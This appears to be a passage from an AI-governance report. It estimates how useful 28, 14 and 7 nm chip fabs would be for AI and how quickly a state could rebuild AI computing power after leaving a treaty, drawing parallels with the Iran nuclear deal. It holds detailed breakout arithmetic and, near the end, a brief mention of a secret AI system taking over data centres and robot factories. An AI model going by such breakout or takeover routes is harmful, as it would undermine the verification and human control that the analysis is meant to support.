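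Someone also has to replace worn parts, trace leaks and find out why a sensor is giving false readings. Toolmakers may gradually build more of this skill into their machines, as happened with PCR, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories once relied on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, as Dennis recounts, but can now buy a machine that does it. A secret fab with old or second-hand machines would benefit less from such improvements.

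AI tools for process work also need records of earlier experiments, failures and repairs. China could use records from its declared fabs, while a country without fabs would have to generate most of its own. So for now, AI would probably help a state with experienced engineers more than one without them. AI is improving quickly enough that this could change during a three-year construction project.

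## Could older chipmaking processes supply useful AI computing power?

A 14 nm fab could supply useful AI computing power, but it would need four to five times as many wafers as a 7 nm fab to build an equally powerful cluster, and the cluster would use twice as much electricity. At 28 nm, the state would need 11 times as many wafers and five times as much electricity as at 7 nm. That makes a large 28 nm training cluster impractical, although the fab could easily supply chips for running existing AI models and for many military tasks.

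### What a newer process provides

Transistor density in Nvidia's chips rose more than sevenfold between the 28 nm and 4 nm processes. The M40, a 28 nm chip from 2015, has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre. The 12 nm V100 has 26 million, the 7 nm A100 has 66 million, and the H100, made with a 4 nm version of TSMC's 5 nm process, has 98 million.

Smaller transistors also use less energy. Each time a circuit switches, it uses an energy of roughly

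E ≈ CV²

where *C* is the circuit's capacitance, which measures how much charge it holds, and *V* is the supply voltage. Shrinking the circuit reduces *C*. Voltage has fallen much less, from about 0.9 volts at 28 nm to about 0.7 at 5 nm, so energy use has improved more slowly than density. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, estimates that a circuit moved from 12 nm to 5 nm takes up 22% of the area, uses 43% of the power and responds in 51% of the time.

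A state with an older process therefore has to make, power and connect more chips. It can save some energy by running the chips more slowly. If the voltage falls in proportion to the speed, a chip at 80% of full speed uses about a third less energy per operation, but the state then needs 25% more chips to do the same work.

### What depends on design instead

Much of the progress in AI chips has come from better design. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a 16 nm chip from 2016. The GB300 has about 2.6 times as much processor silicon, and its process fits about five times as many circuits into each square millimetre, which together account for a factor of 14. Faster transistors could account for another 2.5 at most, leaving a factor of about six for design. The largest design changes, both of which a designer could use at 14 nm, were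 shorter number formats, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit, and circuits built specifically to multiply matrices.

Memory speed also depends little on the processor's process. *Defying Moore* uses this to estimate how much a newer process helps. If a chip spends shares *r* of its time on calculation, on moving data to and from memory, and on other delays, and a new process speeds up each part by a factor *s*, the whole task speeds up by

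S = 1 / (r<sub>c</sub>/s<sub>c</sub> + r<sub>m</sub>/s<sub>m</sub> + r<sub>d</sub>/s<sub>d</sub>)

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes calculation 14.5 times faster in this model but leaves memory unchanged. The task spends 64% of its time on calculation and 26% on memory, so it runs only 2.9 times faster overall.

This result depends heavily on which chip the shares of time describe. The formula requires shares for the older chip, but *Defying Moore* appears to take its 64% from a hypothetical 3 nm chip. If the faster chip spends 64% of its time calculating, the same numbers imply that the 12 nm chip is nearly ten times slower. Developers training large models also try to keep their chips calculating most of the time, so 2.9 looks too optimistic for training.

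*Defying Moore* also simulates a specialised 12 nm chip called Galileo. A version about the size of an H100, which nobody has built, would perform 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second (TFLOPS), compared with 125 for the V100, a real 12 nm chip of about the same size. The best real evidence for specialisation may be the 14 nm chip from the American company Groq, which reaches 188 TFLOPS on a slightly smaller die than the V100's. It does this partly by leaving out external memory, so a large language model has to be spread over hundreds of chips.

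### Real chips from 28 nm to 4 nm

The table compares chips by their makers' published peak speeds. The V100 is made on TSMC's 12 nm process, a refinement of its 16 nm process, so it is a fair guide to what a 14 nm fab could make.

| Process | Chip | Peak speed | Performance per watt (H100 = 100%) | H100e per wafer if every die worked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 nm | Nvidia M40 | 7 TFLOPS | 2% | 0.6 |
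| 28 nm | Google TPU v1 | 92 trillion 8-bit operations | 43% | 8 |
| 12 nm | Nvidia V100 | 125 TFLOPS | 29% | 8 |
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100 | 312 TFLOPS | 55% | 20 |
| 4 nm | Nvidia H100 | 989 TFLOPS | 100% | 63 |

The two 28 nm chips perform very differently because Nvidia built the M40 mainly from general-purpose circuits, while Google built its chip to do little except multiply 8-bit whole numbers. A wafer of Google's chips has about an eighth of the 8-bit performance of a wafer of H100s, which is close to the difference in transistor density. But Google's chip can only run trained models, because training normally needs numbers with fractional parts. Its slow memory also often kept it far below its peak speed.

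### Are older chips too expensive to run?

The standard argument against older processes is that the electricity costs too much. Khan and Mann's *AI Chips* (CSET, 2020) concluded that older AI chips made the overall cost and delay of advanced AI at least ten times greater. Most of that penalty came from electricity, since the older chip cost only 39% more to buy. The paper put the price per chip at $331 for 16/12 nm and $238 for 5 nm, and the price per wafer at $3,984 and $16,988. Those figures imply about 12 chips per wafer at the older node and 71 at the newer one, presumably because the comparison keeps the number of transistors the same.

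Electricity matters less when chips are as expensive as they are now. An H100 and its share of the cooling and networking use about $1,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip itself cost about $31,000 in 2025. A company would still prefer the newer chip, but a state that can't buy H100s could tolerate paying several times as much for power.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

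Huawei's Ascend processors are the best evidence of what a 7 nm process can do without EUV, although TSMC made many of the earlier ones. The Ascend 910B has almost the same specifications as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. *AscSpMM* (2026), a study of matrix software, lists 313 TFLOPS for one version of the 910B and 312 for the A100, with nearly equal memory speeds.

The 910C joins two dies. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists each die at 379 TFLOPS, which gives the pair 77% of an H100's peak performance. The chip's real performance seems to be lower. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire), DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60% as well as an H100. The newer Ascend 950, which has smaller dies, has an even lower peak performance, about half that of an H100.

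Published tests of Ascend chips give different results, largely because they test different software. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on a system of 384 linked 910C chips. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Relative to the chip's theoretical speed, this was better than published results for the H100 and for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. But most of the researchers work for Huawei, and they tuned the software for this one model.

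An outside user had a much harder time. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, reports running two large models on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to write 12 patches to get both models working and turn off several speed-boosting features that gave errors. The chips also crashed intermittently under sustained load.

The software for Huawei's Ascend chips is probably improving quickly. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, October 2026) called it "already mature and well developed", after DeepSeek had released versions of its main programming tools for Ascend. In December the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its M4 model generated 1,589 tokens a second per Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The GB300 has about five times the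 arithmetic performance, so this can't be a direct comparison of the chips. MiniMax compared different models, and it had designed M4 to keep some of its data on solid-state drives because the Ascend has limited memory. The result does suggest that designing a model around a weak chip can make up much of the difference when running the model.

Huawei is also improving the hardware. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has brought its next chips forward by several quarters and doubled the expected 4-bit performance of one of them. Huawei's total output remains far below Nvidia's, but a secret fab doesn't need to match Nvidia, so the Ascend's performance per wafer matters more.

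### Matching 100,000 H100s

Suppose a state wants 100,000 H100e, about the size of the largest cluster in 2024. At 14 nm, with chips like the V100, the calculation goes as follows:

1. An H100 performs 989 TFLOPS and a V100 performs 125, so the state needs 7.9 chips per H100e, or about 790,000.
2. A wafer holds 63 dies of this size. If half of them end up in working chips, the fab must process about 25,000 wafers.
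3. Each chip uses 300 watts, so together they use 237 megawatts.
4. Host computers, networking and cooling roughly double this, to 475 megawatts.
5. Over a year, the cluster uses 4.2 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, the electricity costs $330 million.

The doubling in step 4 is consistent with real clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that xAI's original Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1,500 watts for each 700-watt chip.

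The 7 nm row in the next table uses the Ascend 950, which has two 400 mm² dies per chip. We assume it draws 600 watts, which would make it about as efficient as an A100. No suitable 28 nm training chip exists, so that row assumes a V100-like design with half the transistor density, 50 TFLOPS and a 300-watt power draw. The last column shows how long a fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month would take once its yield had reached 50%.

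| Process | Chips | Processor wafers | Power | Electricity per year | Months of output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 nm | 2,000,000 | 63,000 | 1,190 MW | $830m | 31 |
| 14 nm | 790,000 | 25,000 | 475 MW | $330m | 13 |
| 7 nm | 200,000 | 5,600 | 240 MW | $170m | 3 |
| 4 nm | 100,000 | 3,200 | 140 MW | $100m | 2 |

A mature 28 nm or 14 nm process might have a much better yield. At an 80% yield, the 28 nm fab would need 39,000 wafers, or 20 months of output. A better chip design could reduce the number of wafers even more. With the simulated Galileo chip, the 14 nm fab would need only about 5,400 wafers, slightly fewer than the 7 nm fab needs for the Ascend.

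These results suggest that Khan and Mann's estimate of a tenfold penalty is too high for 14 nm but roughly right for 28 nm. At CSET's 2020 wafer prices, the processor wafers would cost about $100 million at 14 nm and $54 million for the H100. Adding four years of electricity brings the totals to $1.4 billion and $450 million, so 14 nm would cost about three times as much. At 28 nm, the electricity alone would cost more than seven times the H100 total.

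The state could also build a larger 28 nm fab, with about 22,000 wafer starts a month, to match the output of the small 7 nm fab. At the commercial rates given earlier, it would cost about $3 billion, which a state could afford. But it would be a full-size chip factory, and the state would still have to run two million chips.

Older chips can use ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H100 has 3.35 terabytes a second of HBM bandwidth. To keep the same ratio of bandwidth to computing speed, a 125-TFLOPS chip needs about 0.42 terabytes a second and a 50-TFLOPS chip about 0.17. Gaming cards had reached 0.45 with ordinary graphics memory by 2018. A state that can't make HBM might therefore find memory less of an obstacle in a 14 nm project than in a 7 nm one.

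### Power, networks and failures

At 28 nm, the first problem is power. The 1,190-megawatt cluster would use as much electricity as about a million households, based on Pilz and colleagues' comparison for Colossus. China could generate that much, which is about a thousandth of the country's total, but the state would need the output of a large power station at one site or smaller supplies at many. Assuming roughly $10 million per megawatt, the buildings, power equipment and cooling would cost $12 billion at 28 nm and $4.8 billion at 14 nm. Reaching 500,000 H100e would require about 6 gigawatts at 28 nm, 2.4 at 14 nm and 1.2 at 7 nm.

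Networking also gets harder, because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. Suppose *p* chips in a square grid share the multiplication of two large matrices. Each chip does 1/*p* of the work, but the data it must exchange falls only in proportion to 1/√*p*, so total traffic grows in proportion to √*p*. Using eight times as many chips raises total traffic by a factor of about 2.8, and using 20 times as many raises it by about 4.5. Each weak chip can have a slower connection than an H100, but the network has to link more chips and carry more data overall.

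Huawei has shown that good networking can make up for some weakness in the chips. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, a common type of data exchange among 256 processor dies took 152 microseconds on a Huawei system, compared with 194 on a system of H800s. McGuire told ChinaTalk that US government analyses assumed China could link large numbers of chips without losing performance, as long as each chip was reasonably capable.

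Failures may be harder to overcome than networking. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That works out at one failure for every 2,100 days of work by a single chip. If *n* chips fail at this rate, the average time between failures is

T = 2,100 days / n

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would fail every 30 minutes, and a cluster of 200,000 Ascends would fail every 15 minutes if each chip were as reliable as an H100. The 14 nm cluster would fail every four minutes and the 28 nm cluster every 90 seconds. If each failure forced the whole cluster to restart, and a restart took five minutes, the 14 nm and 28 nm clusters would make almost no progress.

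Engineers would have to prevent one failure from stopping the whole training run. They could keep spare chips ready, or divide the chips into groups that work separately for a while before combining their results. Older, cooler-running chips with simpler memory might also break down less often than H100s. But the developers would need new training software as well as a fab, and they would have to debug that software on hardware that nobody else used.

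### Stacking memory on 14 nm chips

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor association, thinks 14 nm chips can do much better than this comparison suggests. In November 2025 Wei proposed placing 14 nm processors directly against 18 nm memory dies, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*. Wei said the result could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips, cut energy use by 85% and cost 57% as much as a conventional system. TrendForce reports that Wei expects to rely on a fully Chinese supply chain.

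The proposal depends on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts on two dies directly, without solder balls. The contacts can be much smaller and closer together, so the processor has far more connections to its memory and the data travels a shorter distance. Both changes save energy. They help most with moving data, which depends more on wiring than on transistors and so suffers least from an older process.

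By the earlier speed formula, stacking would help much more with running a model than with training one. If a chip spends 26% of its time on memory, even infinitely fast memory makes the whole task only 1.35 times faster. But if the chip spends 90% of its time on memory, as it might when generating text for a few users, memory that is five times faster makes the task 3.6 times faster.

Wei's own performance figure also falls well short of Nvidia's. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives it as 120 TFLOPS. If that means 16-bit operations, the chip is about as fast as a V100, and the state would need about eight of them to match one H100's arithmetic speed. A single chip could still match an H100 on tasks limited mostly by memory speed.

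Another objection is that the design is hypothetical, and Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* finds no evidence that it exists. As with HBM, one faulty die can ruin the whole stack, and here the memory also has to work beside a hot processor. Huawei has promoted its own route to better performance, the "Tao Law". According to a report posted on SemiWiki, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it a real breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking and hybrid bonding for nearly a decade. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the comparison, but TSMC's long effort suggests that a secret project couldn't master the technique quickly.

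Stacking could plausibly improve a 14 nm chip over several years, but a state planning a secret fab now would be unwise to count on the 85% energy saving.

### What could an older fab be used for?

Whether older chipmaking processes could supply useful AI computing power depends on how many chips have to work together. The table assumes a fab that starts 2,000 wafers a month and has a 50% yield.

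| Use | 28 nm | 14 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training with 500,000 H100e | Impractical: 13 years of output | Very hard: 5 years | Possible: 14 months |
| One training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running a large model for many users | On a modest scale | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber operations with an existing model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image analysis and drones | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unnecessary |

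**Training a frontier model** is the most demanding use, because the chips have to work on one task for months. A 14 nm fab could perhaps support a cluster of 100,000 H100e if its engineers solved the problem of failures, but a much larger cluster would take too long. But a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would break the draft treaty's limit, needs only 117 H100e for 100 days. At 28 nm, that is 2,300 chips, or about twice as many if the chips can't use 8-bit numbers. The fab could start enough wafers for them in two or three days.

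**Running an existing model** suits older chips much better. The operator can put a separate copy of the model on each group of chips. The groups barely need to communicate, and a failed chip interrupts only one copy. Each group still needs enough memory for the whole model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so storing them at 8 bits each would take at least 21 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

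A 28 nm cluster could still serve many users. At the speed Zuo and colleagues measured, a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could generate text for about 16 million users at once, at 20 tokens per second each. A 28 nm cluster with one-twentieth of that computing power would need about 100,000 chips and 60 megawatts, and could serve several hundred thousand users. These figures exclude the work of processing users' input, and newer models may need several times as much computing power.

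**Cyber operations** need even less hardware if the state already has a capable model. Ten thousand AI agents, each generating 20 tokens a second, would need roughly 100 of Huawei's 910C chips by the same measure. About 500 chips like the V100 could do the same work, and a 14 nm fab could make them from 16 wafers. So few chips would be far easier to hide than a training cluster. The state's main difficulty would be getting a good enough model, which it might train, steal or download.

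**Targeting** often means searching images for vehicles, ships or buildings. Suppose a recognition model needs 500 billion operations per million pixels, and a 28 nm chip performs 15 trillion useful operations a second. One chip could search satellite images of a million square kilometres, at half a metre per pixel, in 37 hours. A hundred chips could do it in 22 minutes. Collecting recent images and checking the results would probably take longer than the calculation.

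**Drones** have to process images on board, so power and weight matter more than total computing power. In *AI-RAN on NPUs* (2026), a study of civilian radio equipment, an 8-watt Ascend chip prepared a radio signal for transmission in 31 milliseconds, while a 25-watt Nvidia module took 65. Radio processing differs from recognising a target, but the power budget is similar. Tesla's 2019 self-driving computer is a closer comparison, because its 14 nm chips interpret video from eight cameras. About 230 dies of that size (260 mm²) fit on a wafer, so a fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month could make about 230,000 working chips a month at a 50% yield. A state would hardly need a secret fab for this, since phones, cars and cameras already contain similar chips and the draft treaty's limits target large clusters.

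## How fast could a state turn its declared fabs to forbidden production after leaving a treaty?

A state that left a treaty while its fabs were making AI chips could produce 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in about seven months, if it worked at the rate Huawei reached in 2026. It would need 13 to 16 months if its fabs had been making phone chips, and longer if they had been idle. These times matter only if the state has few AI chips already, because otherwise it can seize the chips in its declared data centres on the first day.

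### Breakout time in the Iran deal

Breakout time is a term from nuclear arms control, and the 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers made it famous. American negotiators used it for the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, roughly 25 kg, once it stopped complying. Ignoring any uranium that Iran had already enriched, the calculation is

t = W / (n × s)

where *W* is the effort needed to enrich the uranium, *n* is the number of centrifuges and *s* is the work each one does in a year. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units, and one bomb takes about 5,000 of them. Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 old centrifuges, each doing about 0.9 units a year, which gives 1.1 years. A small permitted stock of low-enriched uranium shortened this slightly, so the Americans spoke of about one year.

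Before the deal, the same calculation gave a breakout time of two to three months. Iran was running about twice as many centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, for which it had already done most of the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade.

The one-year target was a judgement about how long other countries would need to respond. Inspectors would probably notice a breakout at a declared site within days or weeks, and the United States wanted the remaining months for diplomacy, sanctions and, if those failed, military action. The target also had a margin of safety, because it left out the time Iran would need to turn the uranium into a weapon. But the one-year breakout time depended on the deal's limits staying in place. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by early 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

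A similar formula works for chips:

T = L + (N − S) / R

Here *N* is the number of chips the state wants, *S* is the number it already has, *L* is the delay before the first new chips are running, and *R* is the number it can add each month. If *S* is at least *N*, the breakout time is zero regardless of the fabs.

Iran had no weapons-grade uranium in 2015, whereas any large AI power would begin with a stock of working chips. It could also reuse those chips for one training run after another, while a bomb consumes its uranium.

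Estimating how many chips are enough is also much harder. Scher and colleagues define breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. On that definition, breakout time runs until the state has trained a dangerous system, and nobody knows how much computing that would take.

### Seized chips come first

China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, if smuggled chips made up about a third of its total. Huawei's 2026 production adds about 880,000. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, large data centres could stay in place under private ownership as long as inspectors had access. A government that expelled the inspectors would therefore immediately have almost 3 million H100e.

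A state that left the treaty could quickly use the chips it already has. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, the site could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in three and a half hours, and 10<sup>26</sup> in two weeks. Real Ascend chips would take longer, but probably not long enough for other states to organise a response.

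New chips would take years to catch up with this stock. After *t* months, the seized chips have done *St* chip-months of work, while chips arriving at a steady rate *R* have done *Rt*²/2. The two are equal when

t = 2S / R

With 2.9 million seized chips and Huawei's 2026 output of 73,000 H100e a month, this takes more than six years. If other states disabled 95% of the seized chips, it would take four months. Fab speed therefore matters most under a treaty that keeps existing chips out of the state's hands.

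The United States would gain even more from seizing chips, because five American companies owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, though some of those chips were abroad. TSMC's first fab in Arizona would need almost two years to make the processors for 14 million H100e at its planned capacity and a 50% yield.

North Korea's breakout followed the same order. It expelled inspectors from its Yongbyon nuclear site in December 2002 and restarted a reactor there about two months later, after an eight-year freeze. A small reactor takes years to produce much plutonium, so North Korea got its first large supply from some 8,000 spent fuel rods already stored at the site. By October 2003 it said it had finished processing them, and it tested its first bomb three years later.

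### Four starting points for a fab

The time a fab needs depends on what it was doing when the state left the treaty.

**A fab that already makes AI chips** needs no preparation because it has the design, the masks, and wafers at every stage of production. If it starts 20,000 AI wafers a month and each takes three months, 60,000 are in progress at any moment. If those wafers held Ascend 950 processors, they would supply about 640,000 H100e at a 30% yield. The state would get these partly finished chips along with the building, and packaging plants would already be finishing chips from earlier wafers.

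**A fab that makes phone chips** on an advanced process already has nearly all the machines it needs to make AI chips, but it has to start with blank wafers because nobody can turn a half-made phone chip into an AI chip. It also needs a set of masks for the AI chip, which might take two or three months to make, unless the state has kept an old set.

Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. If the processor takes about as long, and engineers need another month to install the chips in a data centre that already has power, the first chips would be running six to nine months after the state left the treaty. A state without a suitable AI chip design would need at least another year to develop one, though its engineers could do that in an ordinary office before it left.

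The fab's yield would also fall, because AI dies are larger than phone dies. If 70% of its phone dies worked, about 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work, which is good enough for a state that wants chips quickly.

Most car chips are made on mature processes, so a typical car-chip fab couldn't switch this way. It could make weak AI chips on its existing process, or its owner could add machines and spend years learning a newer one.

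**An intact fab that has shut down** has to restart first. Even a fully staffed fab can need weeks to recover from a power failure, as in Texas in 2021. A fab that had stood idle for years would need fresh chemicals, new seals and pump parts, and workers to replace those who had probably found other jobs. Engineers would have to requalify every machine. Three to twelve months seems a reasonable guess, and closer to three if the owner had kept the clean-room air and pumps running. The state could make masks during the restart.

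**A dismantled fab** would take longest to restart, and the time depends on what happened to its machines. If they are in storage, reinstalling and requalifying them would take about 6 to 15 months. If the treaty's parties destroyed them, the state is in much the same position as one building a secret fab, except that it can work openly. It would need about three years if it could get new machines and much longer if it had to develop its own.

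| Starting point | First new chips running | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips | Days to weeks | 7 months |
| Making phone chips on the same process | 6–9 months | 13–16 months |
| Shut down but intact | 9–18 months | 16–25 months |
| Machines in storage | 12–21 months | 19–28 months |
| Machines destroyed | 3 years to over a decade | 4 years to over a decade |

The table assumes that the state has a suitable chip design, that memory and packaging are ready, and that it adds 73,000 H100e a month once the first chips arrive. The times in the last three rows are probably too short. A fab that has been idle or disassembled will have some of the yield problems of a new one, and its packaging plants may have closed too.

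### What SMIC could do

SMIC is the best real example because it makes most of China's advanced chips. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Other estimates are much lower. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in February and aimed to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Tom's Hardware reports that the bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 a month for all processes at 28 nm and below combined, which would leave considerably fewer for 7 nm. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output, or from different definitions of "advanced".

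SMIC is certainly expanding. In 2025 it planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TrendForce. AnySilicon reports that SMIC added capacity for about 8,000 300 mm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, across all its processes. At that pace it would add 32,000 in a year, so the increase of 15,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for its advanced processes is believable. Most estimates for late 2026 fall between 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month.

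Yield is also uncertain. TrendForce puts the yields of the processes that follow SMIC's N+2 at around 20%. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, miss their target specification, though some of those might still work at a lower speed.

If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascend 950 processors, it could make enough each month for the following number of H100e:

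| Wafer starts per month | 20% yield | 50% yield |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 143,000 | 358,000 |
| 60,000 | 429,000 | 1,073,000 |

Even at the lowest figure, the fabs would produce enough processors for 500,000 H100e in three and a half months, and at the highest they would do so in two weeks. These times exclude the initial delay.

SMIC would have to drop other customers to switch to forbidden production. It has few idle machines, since its fabs were running at 93.7% of capacity (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). But it already moves capacity between products, and its co-chief executive has described adjusting production as Chinese demand grew (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). China would then face a shortage of phone chips, especially if TSMC stopped supplying Chinese phone companies after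 the breakout.

Memory and packaging would then limit production. Huawei's estimated output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 implies that its suppliers can package about 125,000 a month. In H100 equivalents, that is half the lowest figure for SMIC's capacity. So the dispute over SMIC's capacity matters less than it seems to, at least until China can package many more chips.

HBM supply is just as tight. CXMT should be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. If each wafer yields 15 working stacks, about half the number implied by the 50% yield used earlier, CXMT could supply 450,000 stacks a month. An Ascend 950 needs four stacks, so this would be enough for 112,500 chips a month, or about 56,000 H100e.

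The state could avoid this limit by using ordinary memory, as Huawei already does in one version of the chip. A million of those chips would need 128 million gigabytes of it. If a DRAM wafer supplies about 800 gigabytes, CXMT could make that much in roughly two weeks by making nothing else. The chips would be slower, but they could still train models.

A state that planned its departure could also stockpile the parts that take longest to make. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC before its supply ended, according to Patel and colleagues. They also found that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement of American export controls and their enforcement. A state with stockpiled dies and memory could have new chips within one or two months of leaving a treaty, rather than five. Inspectors therefore need to count loose dies and memory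 as well as finished chips.

Other Chinese fabs would add to SMIC's output. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that three new plants for Huawei's AI chips could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. According to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

All these fabs would lose their foreign suppliers the day China left the treaty. Their ASML scanners might run for only six to twelve months without spare parts, so China would have to make most of its new chips in the first year or stockpile parts beforehand.

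### Treaties that leave more time

The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with seized chips mainly by making them easy to find and disable. Parties would have 120 days to gather their clusters into declared buildings, and inspectors might need to be able to reach each building within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Other states would then know what to sabotage or attack, which might deter a breakout.

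The draft also allows for chips that the treaty's governing council could switch off remotely. If this worked, it could leave almost none of the seized stock usable. Scher and colleagues think that mechanisms able to resist a competent state would take two to five more years to develop. Even then, the state would hold the chips and could spend months trying to get around the shutoff.

For fabs, the draft relies on monitoring and on optional limits to annual production. A production limit keeps the stock of chips small, but it does little to slow a breakout if the fab can use its spare capacity to make phone chips, because the owner keeps all the machines and can switch them back. The Iran deal avoided this weakness by limiting the number of centrifuges as well as the amount of uranium. An equivalent rule for chips would limit the number of scanners, packaging machines or HBM lines.

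The draft restricts sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips. Every council member would have to agree to any transfer of the machines, and the council would consider the risk that the buyer might later withdraw from the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep producing for many.

The rules for closed fabs are less clear. Monitoring would cover any fab that could make AI chips, but would end once inspectors were satisfied that the owner had decommissioned or repurposed it. If switching to phone chips counted as repurposing, the state could switch back in well under a year. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was stricter, allowing inspections of former missile factories for 13 years.

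Plan A, from the scenario *AI 2040*, would place most chips where their owner could not defend them for long. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each could destroy its chips as it left. Both would then rely on smaller reserves, which the agreement would set to reflect the balance of power before the deal.

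This arrangement makes the fabs important again. If China's reserve were 200,000 H100e, it would need another 300,000 to reach half a million, which would take about four months at the 2026 production rate. But Plan A lets the world keep building chips for years. If China's production had grown tenfold by the time the deal collapsed, it could make those 300,000 in less than two weeks. Placing data centres abroad doesn't slow fabs at home, so the plan wouldn't leave much time unless it limited the fabs separately.

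One of the plan's designers puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years at about 50%. The designers chose sites near the rival's border because they think both sides are more likely to fight over distant data centres, or to leave them standing.

The table compares treaty designs for a state with China's 2026 production. It assumes that the reserve is small.

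| Treaty design | Chips available on the first day | Time to 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored production, chips at home | The whole declared stock | None |
| AI chip production shut down, chips at home | The whole declared stock | None for many years |
| Data centres near the rival, fabs running | The reserve | Up to 7 months |
| Data centres near the rival, AI fabs shut but intact | The reserve | 16–25 months |
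| Chips and EUV machines destroyed | Hidden chips only | 13–16 months with 7 nm DUV fabs |
| Chips, fabs and toolmakers dismantled | Hidden chips only | Perhaps 10–20 years |

Shutting down production adds almost no breakout time as long as the state keeps its existing chips in the country. If half of the remaining chips failed every five years, a stock of 3 million would take about 13 years to fall below 500,000.

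### Would dismantling everything be safer?

A reader who commented on Plan A online proposed that the United States, its allies and China go much further and destroy a large part of their AI chips, along with their fabs, their EUV machines and the equipment that makes EUV machines. They would also disperse the teams who know how to build them. The reader estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge AI would then take 10 to 20 years, even if every country began at full speed, and governments could use that time to revive the agreement. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest a decade or more.

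This is plausible for EUV, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. A second attempt should be faster because engineers would know what works, but they would have to rebuild thousands of suppliers.

The estimate of 10 to 20 years fails, however, if the agreement spares DUV machines. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips with DUV, and China has plenty of suitable scanners. A country that kept its DUV fabs for phones and cars could be making AI chips again within a year. To make breakout take 10 to 20 years, governments would have to destroy the DUV scanners too, which would eliminate much of the world's ability to make ordinary modern chips. That seems hard to reconcile with the reader's view that the effects outside the AI industry would be small.

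One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips gains little in a world with tens of millions. If governments destroyed 99% of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, the same project would have a third of the remaining AI computing power. The author imagined such a project in 2040, when a decade of research had cut the computing it needed by a factor of ten or a hundred and governments were still arguing over how to restart AI development safely.

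The reader answered that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a hidden project would run out of working chips. They also thought that a secret AI system would be less dangerous in a world without large data centres and robot factories to take over.

Wear alone probably wouldn't stop the project. If half its chips failed every five years, its stock would fall from 100,000 to 25,000 in ten years, but its algorithms would improve at least tenfold over the same period in the author's example. It could also keep some chips switched off as spares. But without new chips its stock can only shrink, so even a small secret fab would be worth far more in a dismantled world than under Plan A.

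## Would a secret fab deliver before it was found?

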